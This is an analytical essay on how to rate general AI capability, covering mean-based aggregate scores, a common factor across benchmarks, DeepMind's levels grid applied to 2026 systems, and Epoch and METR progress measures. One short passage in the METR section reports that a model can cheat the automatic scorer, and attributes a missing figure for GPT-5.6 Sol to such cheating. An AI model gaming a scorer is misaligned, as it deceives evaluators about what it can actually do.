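M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p becomes more negative. The lower p is, the less strong domains can make up for weak ones. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range.

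| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's average is a point higher here than in the original. More importantly, its geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. It comes out at 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶ to keep the formulas working. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between those floors, so we can learn very little from the 16%.

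The combined measure reduces this problem but does not remove it. For the system with nine scores of 90%, Fourati's measure is 32% if the tenth score is zero, 51% if it is 1%, and 70% if it is 10%. Raising the tenth score from zero to 1% therefore adds as much to the measure as raising it from 1% to 10%.

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. The measure's 24% for GPT-5 is closer to those results than 58% is. But there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match. In Fourati's second analysis, which covers 17 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on the same measure but solved only 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

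The second analysis shows that the choice of average can reverse a ranking. From the scores Fourati lists, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%) but a lower harmonic mean (11% against 17%). Its harmonic mean is lower mainly because it scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding screens and 1.0% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The screen score may reflect a real weakness, but the mathematics score probably doesn't, because most people would also score close to zero on those problems. Like variance, a penalty for unevenness therefore makes sense only if the scores share a scale, because otherwise a model can be rated lower just because some tests are harder than others.

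The penalty also depends on how finely testers divide the domains. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning overall, but zero for adaptation, one of the five parts of that domain. When Fourati combines the five parts with a weighted geometric mean, the 70% drops to 19%. If every part of every domain were combined this way, failure in one small part could largely determine the total.

Fourati recommends also publishing the arithmetic mean, and accepts that no single number fully captures general intelligence. Publishing both is sensible, because the gap between the two figures at least shows readers that the profile is uneven.

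### Does one factor explain AI results?

A single rating would be easier to justify if the separate scores all reflected one underlying ability, as people's scores on mental tests partly seem to. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a general factor, g, in 1904. One factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's test results. A single ability could cause this pattern, or the tests could merely draw on overlapping skills.

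In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science.

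Krakauer uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounts for 90% of the variation. Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66% across 591 models.

Part of the 90% only reflects progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Height and vocabulary go together among children of different ages for the same reason, since both increase with age. After Krakauer removes the trend with release date, the first factor still accounts for 77%. It is also stronger than chance would produce, which Krakauer tests by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. This is good evidence that a common factor exists, at least for text-based academic and coding tests.

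The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. The first factor accounts for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising in different ways. With so few models, chance could explain some of the drop. The tests could too, because average scores rose from 59% to 80%, leaving less room for models to differ. An analysis of four later models on four benchmarks hints at a second factor that separates reasoning from recall, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

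Krakauer also removes the common factor and finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are then negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which improving at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. But this method produces negative correlations even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. If some scores are above that average, others must be below it, and with five benchmarks this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

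Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53). These pairs may be real groups of related skills, although the correlation between competition mathematics and advanced science fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one.

Even a stable common factor could have several causes. Krakauer points out that companies train their models on much of the same internet text and tune them for the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they found "achievement" instead of intelligence.

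### Why a common factor is not generality

Krakauer argues that claims about approaching AGI should be claims about how benchmark results correlate. This confuses differences between models with each model's abilities, as an example with three invented models shows.

| Model | Coding | Essays | Remembering last week's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 2% |
| C | 70% | 80% | 3% |

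The three sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet none of the models can remember instructions, and all have very uneven profiles. Adding 80 points to every memory score would make each model much more general but leave the correlations unchanged.

If every model scored between 88% and 92% on every test, and the small differences were random, the scores would have no common factor, even though every model would be broadly capable. The share of variation in scores that one factor explains can therefore fall even as models become more general.

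The analysis cannot include an ability that every model lacks, because a score that never varies cannot correlate with anything. In a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, this would have excluded long-term memory storage.

Newer AI systems often seem to share the same weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several systems. The profiles have similar shapes but different overall levels, with the two Gemini 3 models highest. Language, social understanding and factual knowledge are among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight are among the weakest. A single number could rank these systems fairly well, but it would not show that they tend to have the same weaknesses.

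### A rating or a profile?

A single rating is most useful for ranking systems or following a trend, which is the purpose of indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is a poor basis for choosing a system for a particular job. Morris and colleagues give the example of one model that is very persuasive but often factually wrong and another that is good at hacking but easy to talk out of its safety rules. The two could have the same rating but would need different precautions.

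A profile also contains more information than a single rating. Readers can combine its scores by whatever rule suits them, so an office manager and a safety regulator can use different averages without testing the system again. They cannot tell from GPT-5's overall score of 57% that it had no long-term memory storage. DeepMind's framework reports ten percentiles and no total.

But each entry in a profile is a summary, as GPT-5's zero for adaptation shows. Morris and colleagues think most readers can manage ten to twenty categories, but one US government database lists 232 work activities and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. Testers can publish detailed results below a shorter profile for readers who need to look up one activity. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that even a short profile may confuse some users, and suggest that a system could warn people when they ask for something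 it does badly.

Neither format shows how a system fails. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI is hard to work with partly because its mistakes are unfamiliar, so people can't reliably predict what it will get wrong. A colleague who knows their own weak spots can ask for help. Suppose two systems each process 90% of invoices correctly. One flags the remaining 10% for a person to check, while the other pays the wrong amounts without warning. Both score 90%, so a buyer would need a separate record of what happened to the remaining invoices to know which system to trust.

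## Where do the strongest systems of 2026 fall on the grid?

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, but no 2026 system has an official place on the grid. Any placement has to rely on results that others collected for different purposes. Most of the debate is over whether any system has reached Competent AGI, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

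### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), he pointed out in the same post that Astra had trained on Nvidia's chips. TNW (2026) adds that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where the company built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". All three executives work for companies that sell either Astra or something OpenAI needs to make it, which is a good reason to look at the evidence separately from their claims.

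Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or gave a test for it. So the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Its list also includes ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Researchers have not tested Astra on some of the abilities that these proposals cover.

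The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

The consultancy Forrester partly agreed with Huang. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses criteria it published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. At the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision. The similar name is misleading, because a system that is competent in only one domain would be a Competent Narrow AI on the DeepMind grid. Forrester could therefore be right by its own definition even if Astra is not a Competent AGI on the grid.

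### What the main results can support

None of the testers behind the following results used the grid, so the levels in the last column are inferences.

| Test | Tasks | Human standard | Result | Level it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Real paid freelance projects | A professional's finished work on the same project | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3%; GPT-6 Astra: about 21% | Fable 5.2: Emerging or Competent, depending on the rule and the spread of results; Astra: Emerging |
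| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games with unstated rules | Median actions among people who finished each level | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness; fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels | At least Competent at this kind of learning |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating computer programs | None given with the score | Astra: 72.6% | None without a human baseline |
| Microsoft's diagnosis study | Simulated patients | Generalist doctors with reference materials | MAI-DxO: 83% against 36% on very hard cases | At least Competent Narrow AI, compared with generalists |
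| Riemann hypothesis | One mathematical problem, open since 1859 | No human had proved it | A computer-checked proof found with Claude | Superhuman at one task, with a mathematician's guidance |

#### Freelance projects

Of these tests, the Remote Labor Index is closest to ordinary paid work. It measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also reported scores of about 21% for both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

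These scores limit what the percentiles can be, although they are not percentiles themselves. Suppose the freelancers are typical of people with the relevant skill. A system at or above the 50th percentile on a project should then match or beat the freelancer's work at least half the time, so a system that reached the 50th percentile on every project would score at least 50%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so it can have reached the 50th percentile on at most about 83% of the projects (41.3 ÷ 50).

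The true share could be much lower, because a system at the 41st percentile on every project would get about the same score without reaching the median on any of them. Under a 90% rule, Fable 5.2 is not yet Competent at this work. If "most" means over half, the score alone isn't enough to determine whether it is. Astra's limit is 21 ÷ 50, or 42% of projects, so Astra falls short under either rule. These limits would be too strict if clients mostly hire freelancers who are better than the median skilled adult.

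#### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing the grid's requirement that a general system can learn new skills. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each person had one attempt at a game and received the same information as the AI. Since nobody could practise, members of the public are a reasonable reference group here, even though the grid normally compares systems with skilled adults.

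*ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100% of the games. At least two people independently beat each game, and the designers dropped or revised games that proved too hard. This does not mean that a typical person can beat them all. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which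 is still very large.

The grid rates whole systems, so the higher score is more relevant if users can get the same setup. TNW notes that any developer can use the features involved. The setup is also arguably closer to the conditions people play under, since they don't lose their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is a sensible requirement for testing whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. But even 62.7% may be above a typical person's score, if the 48% estimate for the public games is a fair guide to the private ones.

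The action comparison applies only to Astra with OpenAI's harness. In that setup, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It beat the median finisher on nearly every level, which is enough for a Competent rating at these games. To judge whether it rates Expert, we would need to know how many actions the best tenth of people needed.

Later models have caught up. By November 20, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The order changes with the standard harness. In ARC Prize's December results for that harness, Fable 5.2 came first with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 97.5% to 49.8%. Harnesses can also greatly improve weaker models' results. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

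However, the games are all of one kind, with fixed rules and definite goals. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the test measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

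#### Computer use

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI system can carry out tasks by operating a computer's programs, an ability that matters for a large share of office work. Astra's score of 72.6% means it usually succeeds at the test's tasks, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether that is above or below the median skilled user's score.

Small differences between launch figures are also a poor basis for a rating. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

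#### Medical diagnosis

In Microsoft's study, published in Science on October 22, 2026, doctors and the AI system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On the very hard cases, MAI-DxO scored 83%, while the doctors with reference materials averaged 36%. At most 43% of those doctors (36 ÷ 83) could have matched the system's score, even if all the others had scored zero. MAI-DxO was therefore above the doctors' median if they handled comparable sets of cases. It probably scored far above the median, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether it beat 90% of the doctors.

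Margondai, Rader and colleagues object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the cases in an earlier version of the study were chosen for being extreme. The *Science* study added more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO had a smaller but still large lead, scoring 80% against the doctors' 47%.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive result in the table and the hardest to assign a level. Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

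Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude went far beyond that guidance. The achievement is therefore a joint one between a person and an AI system, which Morris and colleagues would describe on their autonomy scale. Still, mathematicians had guided one another for more than 150 years without finding a proof, so Claude must have contributed far more than another human colleague had been able to offer. On the grid, this is superhuman performance in one area. It raises the general rating only to the extent that mathematical research is part of the task population, and it doesn't show how well Claude plans a conference or calms an angry customer.

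No single system produced all five results. MAI-DxO is specialised for diagnosis, and Astra, which did very well at the games, is far behind Fable 5.2 on freelance projects. A general rating must be based on what one system can do across the whole range of tasks, so picking the best system for each row would make AI look more general than any available system is.

### Learning that lasts, and working with people

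There is almost no evidence on two abilities that Morris and colleagues wanted a benchmark to cover. The first is acquiring a skill and keeping it. Solving an unfamiliar game shows that a system can learn within a session, but Forrester objects that Astra's learning "dies with the run". In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Margondai and colleagues cite the well-known underlying problem, "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on new material in sequence tends to lose some of what it already knew.

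However, a system may be able to learn without changing its model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Such programs are skills that can be saved. If a system could find the right program a month later and adapt it to a new game, it would have learned in the lasting way that matters for the grid.

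ARC Prize did not test retention, and its human participants had no code tools or scratch pad, so the experiment gives no percentile. A fair test of retention would give people and AI systems a variation on the task a month later and let both use any notes or programs they had saved.

Some critics also object to how much training systems need before anyone uses them. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to devour the entire internet. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. This objection is serious if intelligence means efficient learning, as it does for Chollet, but it does not affect a system's level on the grid.

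The other neglected ability is working with people. Forrester considers this Astra's weakest area, arguing that current models are unreliable at clarifying a goal in conversation and do not negotiate trade-offs or adapt to someone's preferences over months. This is plausible, but Forrester gives no measurements to support it. Margondai and colleagues cite TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which agents browse, write code and communicate with simulated colleagues. The best agents completed about 30% of its 175 tasks on their own. However, the study dates from 2024, and an agent could fail a task for reasons unrelated to working with colleagues.

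In a 2025 Turing test, judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. That result shows that models can converse convincingly, though not that they can settle a dispute or notice that a client is unhappy but too polite to complain. Testers don't yet have results that place the leading systems above or below the median person in lasting learning or social skill.

### For and against a Competent rating

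The strongest argument for a Competent rating is that it requires only matching the median skilled adult, and in many fields the best systems do far better than that. When researchers built a test of graduate-level science questions in 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, Margondai and colleagues report. Models passed the experts within about a year. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had matched or beaten professionals in 84.9% of GDPval's comparisons of office work.

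Genewein and colleagues list achievements from several more fields. AI systems have translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them, and produced a proof, formalised in Lean, of a conjecture about quantum computers. Few median professionals could do any of these. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that today's language models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly, so their range is wider than a test of the model alone would suggest.

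Supporters can add that the list of human advantages keeps getting shorter. Margondai and colleagues include solving unfamiliar problems on that list, and describe ARC-AGI-2 as some of the more durable evidence for it. In their data, people succeeded in 62% of attempts at its puzzles, while leading AI systems scored below 5% when it was released in 2025 and were still far behind people at the end of that year. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

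The main argument against is that these systems are unreliable over long projects. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in AI research in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. Those agents are now out of date, but the weakness remains, since Fable 5.2 produces work as good as a professional's on fewer than half of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

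Critics also doubt that systems can detect their own errors. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92%. That is a big improvement, but without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether 51% is worse than the median skilled adult's rate.

Some objections imply a higher standard than the grid's. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, so a system could fall well short of his abilities and still be Competent. His remark would count against that rating only if the system also failed at many things that ordinary skilled people can do. Margondai and colleagues also note that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, but the grid does not require physical work.

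A better objection to the idea that AGI arrived with Astra in particular is that Astra did not lead overall. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Astra was better than its predecessor at long projects but worse at some other tasks, such as banking support and scientific programming. Anyone who dates AGI to September 3 has to explain why Astra's strengths count for so much more than the abilities on which other models matched or beat it.

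Google DeepMind's position in 2026 is that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. This is consistent with the grid, in which excellent results on some tasks cannot make up for failing too many others. Genewein and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, also write of AGI as still to come, perhaps within a decade or less. But DeepMind has not said how general a model must be to count as AGI.

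### Which disagreements are about facts?

New tests could settle part of the dispute. People disagree about how well systems keep what they learn and how well they work with others. It is also unknown how well skilled people do on OSWorld 2.0 and how Fable 5.2's results vary between freelance projects. Evaluators could measure that variation by comparing its work on each project with that of twenty professionals instead of one.

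Even if everyone accepted the same results, they would still disagree about what "most" means, how much weight long projects should get, and whether lasting learning is required. These disagreements interact with those about the results. Suppose that long freelance projects make up 20% of the task population and, generously, that Fable 5.2 reaches the median skilled adult on every other task. Its score of 41.3% on the freelance projects could mean it reaches the median on anywhere from none to 83% of them, so its overall coverage would be between 80% and 97%.

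| Rule for Competent AGI | Rating in this example | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Over half of tasks | Competent | The rule, since every possible value is above 50% |
| At least 90% of tasks | Competent or Emerging | The facts: it must reach the median on at least half of the freelance projects |
| At least 90%, and lasting learning is compulsory | Competent or Emerging | The facts about freelance projects and about lasting learning |

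Two people who agree about every score could therefore rate the system differently if one applies the first rule and the other applies the third. Further testing could lead them to the same rating, but only if the system also met the stricter rule or did much worse than expected on the other tasks.

On current evidence, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are probably Competent AGI if "most" means more than half and the tasks are mainly well-specified ones that people do at a computer. Under that rule, the 2023 rating of Emerging is too low, because these systems, or comparable and earlier models, have done well in too many fields, including graduate science, unfamiliar puzzles and office work. If a system has to pass 90% of a broader set of tasks that includes long projects, social tasks and lasting learning, Emerging is the better-supported rating, because nobody has shown that either system reaches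 the median on enough of them.

The evidence for Expert AGI is much weaker. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so by the same arithmetic it can be at or above the 90th percentile on at most 41.3 ÷ 90, or 46%, of the projects. That is less than half, so it is not Expert at freelance work under any reading of "most", although it belongs in a higher cell of the narrow column for some individual tasks.

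## How could the grid track progress over time?

Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. The strongest systems of 2026 could be rated Emerging or Competent, depending on the rule for assigning levels. This comparison is weak evidence about the pace of progress because different people made the two ratings from different kinds of results.

### What a series of ratings needs

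A change in rating should reflect only a change in the systems. Testers therefore need to give old and new systems comparable tasks and compare both with the same human results.

Reusing tasks also makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose the old version of a system passes 88% of tasks and the new version passes 92%. If each version attempts its own random sample of 400 tasks, the margin of error on the gain is about 4.1 percentage points, so the true gain of four points could easily be mistaken for no gain. If both instead attempt the same 400 tasks, the new version might pass 24 that the old one failed and fail 8 that the old one passed. The gain is again four points, but the margin shrinks to 2.7 because the two versions get the same result on most tasks.

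Testers can't reuse tasks forever, because the answers leak into training data and systems eventually pass nearly every task. When testers replace a test, they need to keep some of the old tasks or have some systems take both versions. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this in January when it enlarged its set of software tasks from 170 to 228. It re-estimated results for 14 of 33 models on the new set, and most stayed within their old error ranges. METR acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed what it was estimating.

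Aguilera Briones considers the move from the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles to the second a model of how to revise a benchmark openly, but notes that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The human baseline also has to stay fixed, including the tools that people may use. Testers can publish a second series for employers that uses an up-to-date baseline, if they label both series clearly.

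### What levels and percentiles hide

Even a well-run series of tests would show little about progress if it reported only levels. Suppose testers apply a 90% rule to five successive versions of a system.

| Version | Tasks at or above the 50th percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Emerging |
| 2 | 40% | Emerging |
| 3 | 65% | Emerging |
| 4 | 87% | Emerging |
| 5 | 91% | Competent |

The level stays the same while coverage rises by 72 points, then changes when coverage rises by another four. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing happened until version 5. Testers can prevent this mistake by publishing the coverage figures along with the level.

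Percentiles have a similar problem at the top of the scale. If human scores follow a bell curve, a system that improves from the average to one standard deviation above it moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th. An equally large improvement, from three standard deviations above the average to four, moves it from the 99.87th percentile to the 99.997th, a change too small to detect with a human sample of practical size.

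Once a system outperforms everyone, its percentile stops rising. Suppose two chess programs are rated 400 and 800 points above the best human player. Both are at the grid's Superhuman level, yet the rating formula predicts that the stronger program would win about 91% of the points in a match against the weaker one. To track progress beyond the human range, testers need a scale that does not depend on how many people a system beats.

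### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes such a scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, including ones that have become too easy and ones that older models never took. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which they call stitching. It is a form of item response theory in which models are the test-takers and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

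expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

An invented example shows how this links models that never took the same test. For simplicity, it sets a to 1 for both benchmarks and the old benchmark's difficulty to zero.

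| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Late | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

The middle model's 73% on the old benchmark gives it a capability of 1. Its 12% on the new benchmark implies that the new benchmark has a difficulty of 3. The late model scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4, five units above the early model's. This comparison depends entirely on the middle model, so a stitched index needs many overlapping results.

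In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace a five-point gain would take about four months, but the two models were released only about two months apart.

The index is good at showing whether the leading models are improving overall. But its zero point and units are arbitrary, and it has no human baseline, so a score of 174 does not correspond to any level on the grid. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

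The index is also a poor measure of generality. A model can raise its score by improving at many things or by improving a lot at the few things that most benchmarks test, and abilities that no benchmark covers don't affect the score. Genewein and colleagues call stitching a "sound framework" for extrapolating capabilities. That is reasonable for the abilities the benchmarks test, but a forecast of the index doesn't predict abilities they leave out, such as lasting memory or social skill.

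### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures how long a task a system can handle. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean.
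2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success at each task length, and finds where it crosses 50%.

The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

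ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall each time the task length doubles. Setting p to one half gives a horizon of 2^(α/β).

On the same curve, the time horizon shrinks sharply as the required reliability rises. If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. METR reports 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring 99% horizons accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

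| Model | 50% time horizon | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | It always failed about a third of tasks lasting 1.5 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | The 95% range is 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | The 95% range is 8.5 to 55 hours |

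The wide ranges come from a shortage of long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR itself called measurements above that length unreliable. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

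METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. From 2019 to 2025, by Cotra's account, it doubled a little less than twice a year, which is just under fourfold annual growth.

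#### How reliable is the trend?

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while treating the human times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the time between doublings.

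An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR (2026) found that its results depend more on the method of analysis as models approach the limit of the test. Correcting one mistake in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, which slightly flattened the curve.

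A system can also cheat by satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the work, which makes its time horizon appear longer unless the cheating is accounted for. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which Metavert attributes to cheating by the model.

#### What the horizon reveals

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, because anyone who has managed a project knows roughly what a day's work is. But it does not give a percentile, because METR takes its times from people who succeeded. A system that completes half of all 16-hour tasks might be better or worse than the median professional, depending on how many professionals would fail them.

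The horizon also covers a narrow range of work, mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons in other fields, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) likewise treats the horizons it calculates for mathematics problems as specific to its tasks and human baseline.

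Even within AI research, how well models perform depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding because a program can check the answers, but good judgement is much harder to check.

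Testers could use time horizons to measure generality by calculating one for each field and reporting, for example, that a system has a horizon of at least a day in 12 of 20 fields. This would replace the grid's percentiles with task length, and it could still show progress after a system outperformed every human. It would work poorly for short tasks such as comforting a friend, which takes no longer to do well than to do badly.

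### Does an equal step mean an equal gain?

Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. These trends are compatible because whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the units. In METR's formula, α rises by a fixed amount, β, each time the horizon doubles, so if α grows steadily, the horizon in hours grows exponentially.

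Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that there is no good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. To say that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, people need a scale whose units are all the same size, like a thermometer's, and no measure of AI capability has one.

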